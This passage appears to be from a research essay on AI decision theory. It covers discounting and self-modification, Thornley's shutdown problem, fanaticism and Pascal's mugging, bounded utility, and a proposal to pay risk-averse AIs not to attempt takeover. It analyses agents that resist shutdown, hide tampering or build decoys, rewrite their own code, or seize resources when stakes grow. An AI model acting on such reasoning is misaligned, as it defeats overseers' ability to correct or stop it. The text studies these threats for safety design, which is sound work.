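In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) considered a planner who maximizes the weighted sum of a group's welfare. They proved that if the planner gives weight to members with different discount rates, it cannot keep both its plans and the weights fixed. If the planner always discounts from the same starting date, a plan that is best today remains best tomorrow, but the patient members gain influence as time passes. If the planner returns to the original weights at every date, nobody gains influence, but the planner may overturn earlier plans.

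Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner splits it equally between them. Ada spends quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who reapplies the original weights sees two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and gives some of Bertha's money to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and they prefer the fixed starting date in such a case. They think reapplying the weights is more realistic when successive generations decide how fast to pump a nation's oil, because each generation decides by its own opinions.

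Suppose a single agent starts with two equally weighted concerns. One halves the value of paperclips with every year of delay, and the other doesn't discount. The agent can have 100 paperclips in year 10 or 120 in year 11, and today it prefers to wait for the 120. If it keeps discounting from today's date, by year 10 the discounting concern counts for less than a thousandth as much as the other, and the agent still waits. If it restarts its discounting in year 10, the 100 are worth 100 and next year's 120 are worth 90, so it takes the 100.

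With a fixed date, even a very small undiscounted concern gains influence over time. In the agent with annual rates of 1% and zero, its weight relative to the main concern doubles every 69 years, and the two are equal after about 4,600 years. If the main concern is instead discounted by 1% an hour, this takes about 4,600 hours, or a little over six months.

The two cases also differ in whether the agent has a reason to modify itself. An agent that discounts from a fixed date expects to keep following its present plan, so it has no reason to change how it discounts or to remove the undiscounted concern, whose growing influence is already part of the plan. An agent that restarts its discounting can foresee that it will abandon its present plan. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to fix the starting date at today, which would prevent the reversal and let the undiscounted concern gain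 influence from then on. So developers who saw such an agent behave impatiently year after year could not assume that it would stay impatient once it gained access to its own code.

Hard horizons can have the opposite effect. An agent that always cares about only the next five years will care, three years from now, about years it ignores today. By its present standards, any effort it later spends on those years is wasted. It therefore has a reason to replace the rolling horizon with a fixed end date, which would limit its reach.

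Developers could try to find out which kind of agent they have, but they would need to ask it more than once. Millner and Heal criticise a laboratory study of group decisions for inferring inconsistency from one-off choices. In a proper test, the experimenter lets the subject choose a plan, carries out the first step and then offers the choice again.

### Patience and the shutdown button

Developers might respond by making the whole agent impatient. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives reasons to expect this to have drawbacks. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

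Thornley's third theorem concerns an agent that gets some amount of utility at each timestep. The theorem assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and complete, so for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Finally, it assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories that have the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown.

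The theorem then applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it would give up a little utility at an earlier step for a large enough gain at a later one, and would turn down a little extra utility at the earlier step to avoid a large enough loss at the later one.

To see how the proof works, compare an ordinary run with one that goes identically until someone presses the button. By completeness, there are three possibilities:

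- If the agent prefers the ordinary run, it likes a run with an early sacrifice and a larger later gain even more. So it prefers making that sacrifice and continuing to being shut down.
- If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers shutdown to a run with an early gain and a larger later loss. It will forgo the early gain to be shut down.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

Whether the agent prefers to prevent a later shutdown or cause one, there is a case in which it would give up earlier utility to do so. The more patient it is, the more it will give up for the same later gain.

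Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. He suggests that, to be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. An agent with this preference that assigns zero value to a step with no discoveries will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

The theorem is about preferences, and Thornley says only that it "suggests" the agent is willing to spend resources on the button. It doesn't show that the agent will ever have the opportunity to do so. When the agent prevents shutdown, it also gets more than an ordinary run in return for its sacrifice, because it receives the larger later gain.

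Useful work requires some patience because most of it involves doing one thing now for the sake of another later. Each action begins a new step, so an agent that cared only about the next step would never open a ledger to correct it. Thornley expects such agents to look like they are "flailing wildly." He thinks that, in general, more patient agents can be more useful and will also give up more to control the button.

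He considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, build a decoy or talk people out of pressing it. The dislike might also be too weak. It could prevent tampering throughout training but fail in deployment, when the agent finds a chance to achieve its goals more fully than ever before. This is stakes magnification with a dislike of tampering in place of the day's accounts, and it can happen even if the agent has no concern for distant galaxies.

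### A middle level of patience

An agent can be patient enough for useful work but far too impatient to pursue galaxies. At a discount rate of 1% a day, for example, a project that pays off in a month keeps 74% of its value. A payoff at the nearest star, more than four years away even at the speed of light, keeps about a five-millionth of its value, and one on the scale of the Milky Way keeps almost none.

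The shutdown button is harder to handle with discounting. Suppose the agent produces the same amount every day, and a shutdown would end this permanently. If the agent discounts the future at 1% a day, its whole future output is worth 100 days' work, so it would give up almost that much to keep running. That rate is too steep for year-long projects, because a payoff a year away keeps less than 3% of its value. At 0.1% a day the payoff keeps about 69%, but the agent would give up almost 1,000 days' work to avoid shutdown.

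Thornley calls impatience a promising approach and suggests training agents with rewards that shrink over time. He says the key question is whether people can ensure that tampering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. He also mentions giving up completeness, so that an agent could lack a preference between a shorter and a longer run without being exactly indifferent. Even if discounted rewards produced an agent with the intended discount rate, ordinary testing could not rule out that it also had an undiscounted concern with a weight of 10⁻²⁰.

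A short horizon also protects only against stakes that arrive slowly. The Solar System's sunlight is more than two billion times what people can draw on now, which is about 31 doublings. An AI that could double the energy it controlled every year would get there in 31 years, and a discount rate of 1% a year would leave more than 70% of the sunlight's value. With monthly doublings, it would get there in under three years. No economy has grown at anything like that pace, and the growth would have to slow once the AI ran out of nearby sunlight.

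Still, an agent with a five-year horizon and monthly doubling would face stakes two billion times today's. If today's resources count as one unit, that is far above the earlier threshold of about ten million, which assumed a weight of one in a million and one-in-ten odds. Such an agent could have strong reasons to seize the Solar System's energy even if it cared nothing about what happens after year five.

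## Fanaticism: tiny probabilities compared with small weights

The agents so far have ranked their options by expected value, which is the argument's second premise. Many philosophers distrust expected value when a vast payoff has a tiny probability. Stakes magnification uses almost the same arithmetic, with a tiny weight in place of the tiny probability, but ignoring very unlikely outcomes gives an agent little protection from it.

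### Pascal's mugging

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can buy malaria nets, which will certainly save one life, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be everywhere in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

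The puzzle arises even when all values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a probability ε of V (and otherwise nothing) is better than v for certain. The probability is fixed first, and the prize is then made large enough to compensate. An agent that maximises expected value fits the definition if its values have no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε will do. For example, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁹ lives is better, for such an agent, than saving a billion lives for certain.

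In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back by magic. Pascal maximises his expected number of happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

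The mugger succeeds because he can raise the prize after hearing the probability. Pascal could resist if the probability he assigned fell as fast as the promised prize grew. Yudkowsky had posed the problem for AI in an earlier blog post, *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. People dismiss such offers, but if an AI calculated the probabilities, tiny differences between them would dominate its choices unless those differences cancelled exactly.

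### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a sensible agent cannot easily refuse such offers. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and cuts its probability by a tenth of a percent.

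| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | about 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night.

One response is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. Another response is to turn down one of the trades, which they call timidity. A timid agent holds that, at some point, no finite increase in the prize can make up for even a slight drop in its probability. Anyone who rejects both responses has to give up transitivity, because they must say that every ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

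Giving up transitivity can leave an agent open to exploitation. If it prefers each new ticket to the old one, but prefers the certain year to the last ticket, the devil can charge it a small fee to swap back and then start again.

Recklessness also has stranger drawbacks. Consider the St Petersburg gamble, which has a one-half chance of paying 2 units of utility, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every possible payout is finite. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore want to exchange any payout it received for a fresh gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build a gamble with this property for any reckless agent that accepts some weak principles of rationality, even one that doesn't maximise expected utility.

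Reckless agents are also likely to become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that could build a utopia but is not quite certain that infinite value is impossible. It spends nearly all its resources searching for infinite value and continues even after finding none.

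### The costs of timidity

Timidity can require an agent to reject what seems a clear improvement. Suppose a timid agent holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves the 1,000. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it has a fault and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. After a thousand such redesigns, the ticket gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. The timid agent must therefore reject at least one redesign, even though each has a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

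Timidity also makes choices on Earth depend on events far away. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, and distant galaxies already contain enough good things to bring it close to that limit, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would make the world almost no better. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, since nothing anyone does about poverty affects those galaxies.

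They find two more problems in every timid theory they examine, though they don't prove that all timid theories must have them. One is extreme caution. Suppose that ten billion (10¹⁰) happy years is close to the most that any life can be worth, and that an agent must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but the misery on tails lasts one second longer. A timid agent may choose the first to avoid the extra second.

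The other problem is that a timid agent still favors some long shots. In a utopia with a long and happy recorded history, historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is already so near the upper limit on value that a modest benefit to everyone alive barely counts. If they are false, benefiting a few people counts for much more. A timid agent may therefore prefer helping a few people only if there was a conspiracy to helping everyone only if there wasn't, even though a conspiracy is unlikely.

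These are objections to timidity as a theory of what is good, and several of them matter little to someone building a bookkeeping system. It does little harm if the system undervalues a second inhabited galaxy. It is more worrying if the system's conduct depends on its beliefs about distant galaxies, because its developers would have trouble checking those beliefs.

### How a weight differs from a probability

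In the threshold calculation, a tiny probability of success and a small weight on the distant future have similar effects. An agent gives up one unit of near-term value when w × p × S exceeds 1 − w, where w is the weight, p is the probability of success and S is the stakes. An agent with a weight of one in a million and a 50% chance of success makes the sacrifice once the stakes pass about two million. An agent with a weight of one half and a one-in-a-million chance makes it once they pass about one million.

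But their situations are very different. The first agent gets what it wanted half the time. The second almost always sacrifices something for nothing, which is what seems mad about Pascal's bargain.

An agent should also revise a probability when it gets new evidence. If Pascal learns that the mugger has made the same promise to a hundred people and never kept it, he should lower his estimate and keep his wallet. But a weight isn't an estimate, so the bookkeeping system could learn everything about the Milky Way without finding a reason to care less about tea. People can therefore argue an agent out of a long shot, or improve security to make the attempt less likely to succeed, but they have to change the agent to change a weight.

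Probabilities also have a fixed scale, so "ignore anything less likely than one in a million" is a definite instruction. A one-in-a-million cut-off for weights would be indefinite, because the size of a weight depends on the units in which the agent counts tea drinkers.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend versions of his idea. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simplest version fails. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cut-off, and an agent that ignored them all would see no value in the ten years. They suggest a repaired version, in which the agent ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. This still gives strange results near the cut-off, where a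 chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

Smith argues for a cut-off on the grounds that real agents have limited time and computing power and can't be expected to work with perfect precision. A reasonable rule must therefore allow for small errors, including the error of treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that a rule with this allowance would need a margin of error too. If an agent may ignore probabilities below ε, it may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

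Monton argues that people live only once and can't repeat a long shot often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But he thinks how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different agents, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed.

Suppose a cut-off is defensible anyway, and developers make the bookkeeping system ignore probabilities below one in a million. Suppose also that its weight on the long run is one in a million. If it gets a 50% chance at stakes of ten million, the product w × p × S is 5, so the system gives up a unit of near-term value to try. The cut-off makes no difference, because a 50% chance is far above it.

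A cut-off can delay the change in the system's behaviour, but it also makes the change more abrupt. Suppose 10³⁶ lives are at stake and the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which gives an expected 10²⁷ lives. A system without a cut-off would already neglect the accounts, while one that ignores chances below one in a million would go on keeping them. Once its abilities improve enough to raise its chance of success past one in a million, the expected number of lives exceeds 10³⁰ and it switches to pursuing the long run all at once, though its developers would have seen only careful bookkeeping until then.

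A cut-off may also fail while the agent's influence is still tiny. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a fully general refusal of long shots conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. According to an online summary of the paper, people trying to prevent a catastrophe rarely face a choice between near-certain failure and a sure good. More often, survival and disaster are both already quite likely, and people's actions shift the odds slightly.

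The same could be true of tea. Suppose there is already a 30% chance of a galaxy full of tea drinkers, and the bookkeeping system can raise it to 30.000001%. The increase is one in a hundred million, well below the cut-off. But neither a galaxy full of tea drinkers nor its absence is improbable, so a rule that discards improbable outcomes would discard neither. With stakes of 10¹⁵ and a weight of one in a million, the increase is worth 10 units of near-term value.

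### Low confidence in a moral theory

Small numbers also cause trouble for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Ord examine a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each theory's score for an option by the person's credence (degree of confidence) in that theory.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory on which it has an absolute duty to save the person it can see.

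| | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. The theory it almost entirely rejects has settled the matter, because its scores are so much larger.

Szabo and colleagues define this worry formally. A method of combining theories is k-fanatical, for some k between 0 and 0.5, if it is always possible to add new theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the result. The new theories dominate if the combined ranking is the one they would give on their own and differs from the one the original theories would have given. A method is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

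| Method | What it compares | When it is fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | The average score, weighted by credence | For every k (Pascalian) |
| Maximin | The worst score from any theory | For every k (Pascalian) |
| Trimmed mean | The average after dropping extreme scores, up to a set share of credence at each end | Only for k above that share |
| Highest median | The middle score, weighted by credence | Never |

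If the robot trims up to 10% of its credence from each end, it discards the duty-based scores and goes left. The median gives the same answer, but once a theory has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that theory, even if another implies that an option would be a catastrophe. Szabo and colleagues therefore suspect that moderate trimming is best.

Trimming is harder to apply to the bookkeeping system because its weight on tea, unlike a credence, has no fixed scale. Before trimming the concern for tea, the system's developers would have to decide what share of influence it has.

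Beckstead and Thomas reach a more general result using a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a person and every moral theory they take seriously rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that the person prefers gamble A to gamble B whenever all of these theories rank A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. Then the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If any of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so any credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless.

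The same algebra applies when the items in the sum are an agent's own concerns. An agent that meets these conditions must add its concerns together, so a single unbounded concern makes its utility unbounded, however small that concern's weight. Beckstead and Thomas note that people could treat the result as a reason to drop the conditions. Under a rival view, My Favourite Theory, a person acts on the theory they find most credible and ignores the rest.

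### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism than the consequences of rejecting it. He thinks we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

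His main argument is a dilemma. Someone who rejects fanaticism must think that, for some small probability and some guaranteed good v, no prize at that probability is better than v, however large the prize. If they also think that a large enough prize at that probability can be better than a smaller guaranteed good, then multiplying every value in the comparison by the same number can reverse their ranking, even though the two options keep the same structure.

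If fanaticism is false, there is some tiny probability at which no prize, however large, is better than even a trivial good that is certain. Between that probability and certainty, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

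This argument does less to show what an AI would do. Wilkinson allows that scale can reasonably matter for dollars or apples, since a person's hundredth apple may be worth less to them than their first. He denies this for moral value, where one more unit is by definition one unit better. The bookkeeping system's preference for tea isn't a measure of moral value, so the system would not be making a mistake if each additional billion tea drinkers mattered less to it than the last. Wilkinson's argument may persuade a moral philosopher to become fanatical, but whether a trained system is fanatical depends on what its training produced.

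### Tarsney's background uncertainty

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looks for a rule that requires taking ordinary good bets but not the most extreme long shots. He starts from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. On its own, this principle leaves many pairs of options unranked. For example, neither one unit for certain nor a 10% chance of 1,000 units dominates the other, because the first has the better chance of reaching a total of 1 and the second has the better chance of reaching a total of 500.

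Tarsney proposes taking into account everything else the agent cares about. An agent that cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value already exists, and this uncertainty affects how likely each option is to bring the total up to a given level.

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are unusually likely. Half of the probability lies within 10 units of the centre. Before the agent acts, the total has a 50% chance of reaching the central value. Taking the certain unit raises this chance to 53.2%, and taking the gamble raises it to 55.0%. The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other level, so it now dominates. If half of the probability lay within one unit of the centre, the certain unit would raise the chance to 75% and the gamble to 55%, and neither would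 dominate.

The less likely a prize is, the more background uncertainty an agent must have before Tarsney's rule requires it to gamble. According to Wilkinson, if the prize is large enough, a Cauchy distribution is wide enough when half of its probability lies within v/ε of the centre, where v is the guaranteed payoff and ε is the probability of the prize. If the guaranteed payoff is one unit, that distance is 10 units for a one-in-ten chance and a billion units for a one-in-a-billion chance. When the chance is small enough, the agent's uncertainty is too narrow and the rule permits it to decline the gamble.

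This does little to limit stakes magnification. Wilkinson notes that, in Tarsney's view, our uncertainty about how many inhabited planets exist is probably wide enough to make many one-in-a-billion gambles compulsory. The bookkeeping system cares about how many of the people who ever live drink tea, so it has the same kind of background uncertainty. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, with half of the probability within 10²⁰ tea drinkers of the centre. At a weight of one in a million, 10²⁰ tea drinkers are worth 10¹⁴ units of near-term value. The system would then have to give up one near-term unit for a chance as small as one in 10¹⁴, if the prize were large enough.

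Wilkinson also objects to letting unaffected events matter in this way. In his example, all of the agent's uncertainty concerns how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and years of archaeology could remove it. The agent knows that it would not judge the gamble better than the certain good whatever the archaeologists found, yet it must judge the gamble better until they finish. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection, and he thinks that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces it unless they accept something worse. Tarsney defends the dependence on background uncertainty and sees it as an advantage of his rule that it avoids the paradoxes of infinite expected value.

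### When expected utility is undefined

Those paradoxes raise a more basic difficulty for the second premise. An agent can't rank its options by expected utility if they have no expected utilities. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2018, first posted in 2007) shows how this can happen to an agent that considers every possibility a computer program could describe.

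In de Blanc's model, the agent gives the environment an input and receives an output, both whole numbers. It doesn't know which function connects them. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations so far.
- Those probabilities don't shrink too fast. A computer could calculate a positive lower bound for each of them.
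- Utility is unbounded, and its size stays at or above some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

The expected utility of an input is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times the utility of its output. De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge for any input the agent hasn't yet tried.

The proof relies on how large the output of a short program can be. If all programs are listed in order, the largest output among the first n repeatedly overtakes any computable function as n grows. The probabilities of the hypotheses can't shrink quickly enough to compensate, because they have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility sum, or at most −1, so the sum can't converge. A computable utility function thus gives this agent well-defined expected utilities only if the function is bounded.

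A second paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2018), first posted in 2009, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives and has no upper limit (in a sense that a program could verify), the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc notes that the agent could avoid this by caring about something other than its own perceptions, using a utility function that no computer could calculate, or considering fewer hypotheses. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

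Giving the concern a small weight doesn't solve this problem. If the expected number of tea drinkers is undefined, a trillionth of it is undefined too, and so is the total after adding the value of a day's accounts. Under de Blanc's assumptions, a bookkeeping system with an unbounded concern for tea, however small its weight, could not use expected utility to choose between two ledger layouts.

No real system considers every computable hypothesis, and stakes magnification can occur with stakes that are very large but finite. A system that was certain the universe could never hold more than 10⁴⁵ people would have a finite expected number of tea drinkers for every option. It could then rank its options by expected value, and its concern for tea could still outweigh the accounts.

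## Bounded utility functions as a remedy

De Blanc suggested bounding utility functions so that expected utilities converge. A bound can also prevent stakes magnification in a finite universe, because it contradicts the argument's third premise, that long-run value keeps growing with resources.

Suppose long-run value L can't fall below zero or rise above some number B. Then the long run can never add more than wB to the agent's total, however many galaxies it wins. Giving up c units of near-term value costs the agent (1 − w)c, so it will never make that sacrifice if

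wB < (1 − w)c.

The result no longer depends on the stakes or the probability of success. With a weight of one in a million and a B of 100,000, the whole future is worth at most a tenth of a unit of near-term value to the agent, so it would not give up one unit for a planet or even for the Virgo Supercluster. Likewise, if the bookkeeping system placed no value on extra tea drinkers after the first hundred billion, all the tea in history would be worth a tenth of a day's accounts.

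The bound has to be low, because if B is ten billion, wB is 10,000, and the agent would give up thousands of units for a good enough future. The size of the near-term loss matters too. A system with a wB of 0.1 won't ruin a day's accounts for the sake of tea, but it might let through an error if the loss is only 0.01.

### Hard caps, smooth bounds and logarithms

Value can level off in several ways. Imagine three agents that want dollars:

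- The first has a hard cap. Every dollar counts equally up to $1,000, and further dollars count for nothing.
- The second approaches a bound smoothly. Its utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/1000), which gets ever closer to 1.
- The third has logarithmic utility, ln(1 + x/1000), which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

Each agent starts with nothing and gets an even chance of winning a prize. The table shows the certain payment that each would find as good as the gamble.

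| Prize | Hard cap | Smooth bound | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $49 | $49 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $380 | $414 |
| $1 million | $500 | $693 | about $30,600 |
| $1 trillion | $500 | $693 | about $32 million |
| $10³⁶ | $500 | $693 | about $3 × 10¹⁹ |

With a $100 prize, the agents are almost impossible to tell apart. With a large prize, both bounded agents would accept less than $1,000 in place of the gamble, while the amount the logarithmic agent would require keeps rising as the prize grows.

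Even so, a logarithm has much the same effect as a bound. The utility of 10³⁶ dollars is about 76 on this scale, which adds less than a ten-thousandth of a unit at a weight of one in a million, so no amount of resources in the reachable universe would make such a concern outweigh a day's accounts.

The logarithmic agent is hard to buy off. It would demand nearly 80,000 times the world's total wealth, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) puts at $400 trillion, to give up an even chance of 10³⁶ dollars. It is also still vulnerable to Pascal's mugger. For the agent to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a payout to a certain $1,000, the mugger would only have to promise about 10³⁰¹⁰³³ dollars, even though no galaxy could supply that much.

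### What the cap applies to

A utility function that caps one quantity may leave another uncapped. Suppose it limits how much any one person's enjoyment of tea can count, but not the number of people. Total enjoyment then has no limit. Similarly, an AI that doesn't value dollars beyond the first thousand but always wants more paperclips may refuse every large cash prize and still have a reason to seize a steelworks to make more of them.

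*Risk-Averse AIs* considers a cheap scheme in which developers train an AI to be risk-averse about points and then reward it with points. The AI might also come to care about paperclips without being risk-averse about them, and a takeover could then still seem worthwhile to it. The paper therefore recommends training on real resources, such as money and computing power, which an AI can use to get almost anything it wants.

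Suppose training makes a risk-neutral paperclip-maker risk-averse in dollars, although each dollar still buys one more paperclip. Then the AI has become irrational, become wrong about what money can buy, or changed its goal. Either of the first two would make it do poorly in the rest of its training, so its goal has most likely changed. *Risk-Averse AIs* offers this as a conjecture. It is less convincing for a concern as faint as the one for tea, which would hardly alter any choice the trainers could observe.

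How quickly utility approaches its bound matters as well as how high the bound is. Suppose the bookkeeping system never values tea at more than ten days' accounts, and the value approaches this limit as 10(1 − e^(−x/s)), where x is the number of tea drinkers and s sets the speed. If s is a million, a small country could satisfy the system, because once there are 2.3 million tea drinkers, all further ones together are worth only one day's accounts. If s is 10³⁶, the bound is just as high, but the system needs 2.3 × 10³⁶ tea drinkers to reach the same point, which would take a galaxy.

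### Paying an AI not to take over

The main proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* depends on making the AI's utility approach its bound quickly. The paper's example is an AI that has ended up wanting paperclips. If the AI openly starts making them, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by attempting a takeover. Paying the AI would give it something to lose, since it could spend its wages on paperclips (after some vetting) and would forfeit those wages if it attempted a takeover and failed.

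The risk-neutral AI in the first section, with its 50% chance of success, would want more than half the universe. The size of the offer is only part of the problem, because an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer.

Now give the AI constant absolute risk aversion. Its utility is 1 − e^(−αx), where x is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. The paper's main example sets α at 0.01. A failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, and a successful one brings so much that its utility is practically 1, so an attempt with a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. The payment that makes cooperation exactly as good satisfies

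0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.5.

This gives e^(−0.01x) = 1/51, so x is 100 times the natural logarithm of 51, or just over $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. With that much money, the AI has 98% of all the utility that wealth could give it, and gaining the rest of the universe would add the other 2%.

If p is the AI's chance of a successful takeover and q is the chance that people pay, the necessary payment is just above

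(1/α) ln(q / (q − p)).

| Chance of successful takeover | Chance of payment | Payment needed (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% or less | No sum is enough |

If an AI's utility function is bounded, the amount it could gain from a takeover has almost no effect on the payment needed to dissuade it. That payment depends mainly on whether the AI thinks people are more likely to keep their promise to pay than it is to win. An AI that was nearly certain of victory would therefore attempt a takeover despite the offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this limitation and proposes making deals with weaker AIs first, in the hope that their work can be used to align the stronger ones.

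If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a system that produces 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, that is 1.2 cents per million tokens, or about 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. The paper advises paying every running copy of the AI separately, because one copy may not care whether another gets paid. It also advises paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them. If the AI turns out to have good aims, it will probably spend its pay on things that people value, so the money would not be wasted.

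A larger α would make takeover even less attractive, but it would encourage petty theft. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, theft has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperation 0.50. With α at 0.1, theft has 0.63 and cooperation 0.51, so the AI steals.

Developers have much more room for error if α is too low. At an α of 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about everyday sums, so it is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. The necessary payment rises ten-thousandfold to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which *Risk-Averse AIs* considers affordable for a superintelligent worker. Developers could therefore miss their target for α by a factor of thousands and still have an AI they could pay to cooperate.

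### Why this kind of risk aversion

CARA's bound is one reason to choose it, since without a bound some prize would always be large enough to outweigh people's offer.

With most other bounded functions, however, an agent becomes more willing to gamble as it gets richer. Consider the function from the first section that divides wealth by wealth plus 100. An agent with that function and no money would accept about $83 in place of an even chance of $1,000. If it already had a million dollars, it would want almost $500, like a risk-neutral agent. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 would accept about $69 in both cases. Extra wealth b multiplies every difference in its utility by e^(−αb), which leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that this makes CARA a poor description of people, but the same property means that years of wages shouldn't make an AI readier to gamble on a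 takeover.

The same property lets trainers reward an AI for choosing the right gamble without knowing how much money it thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

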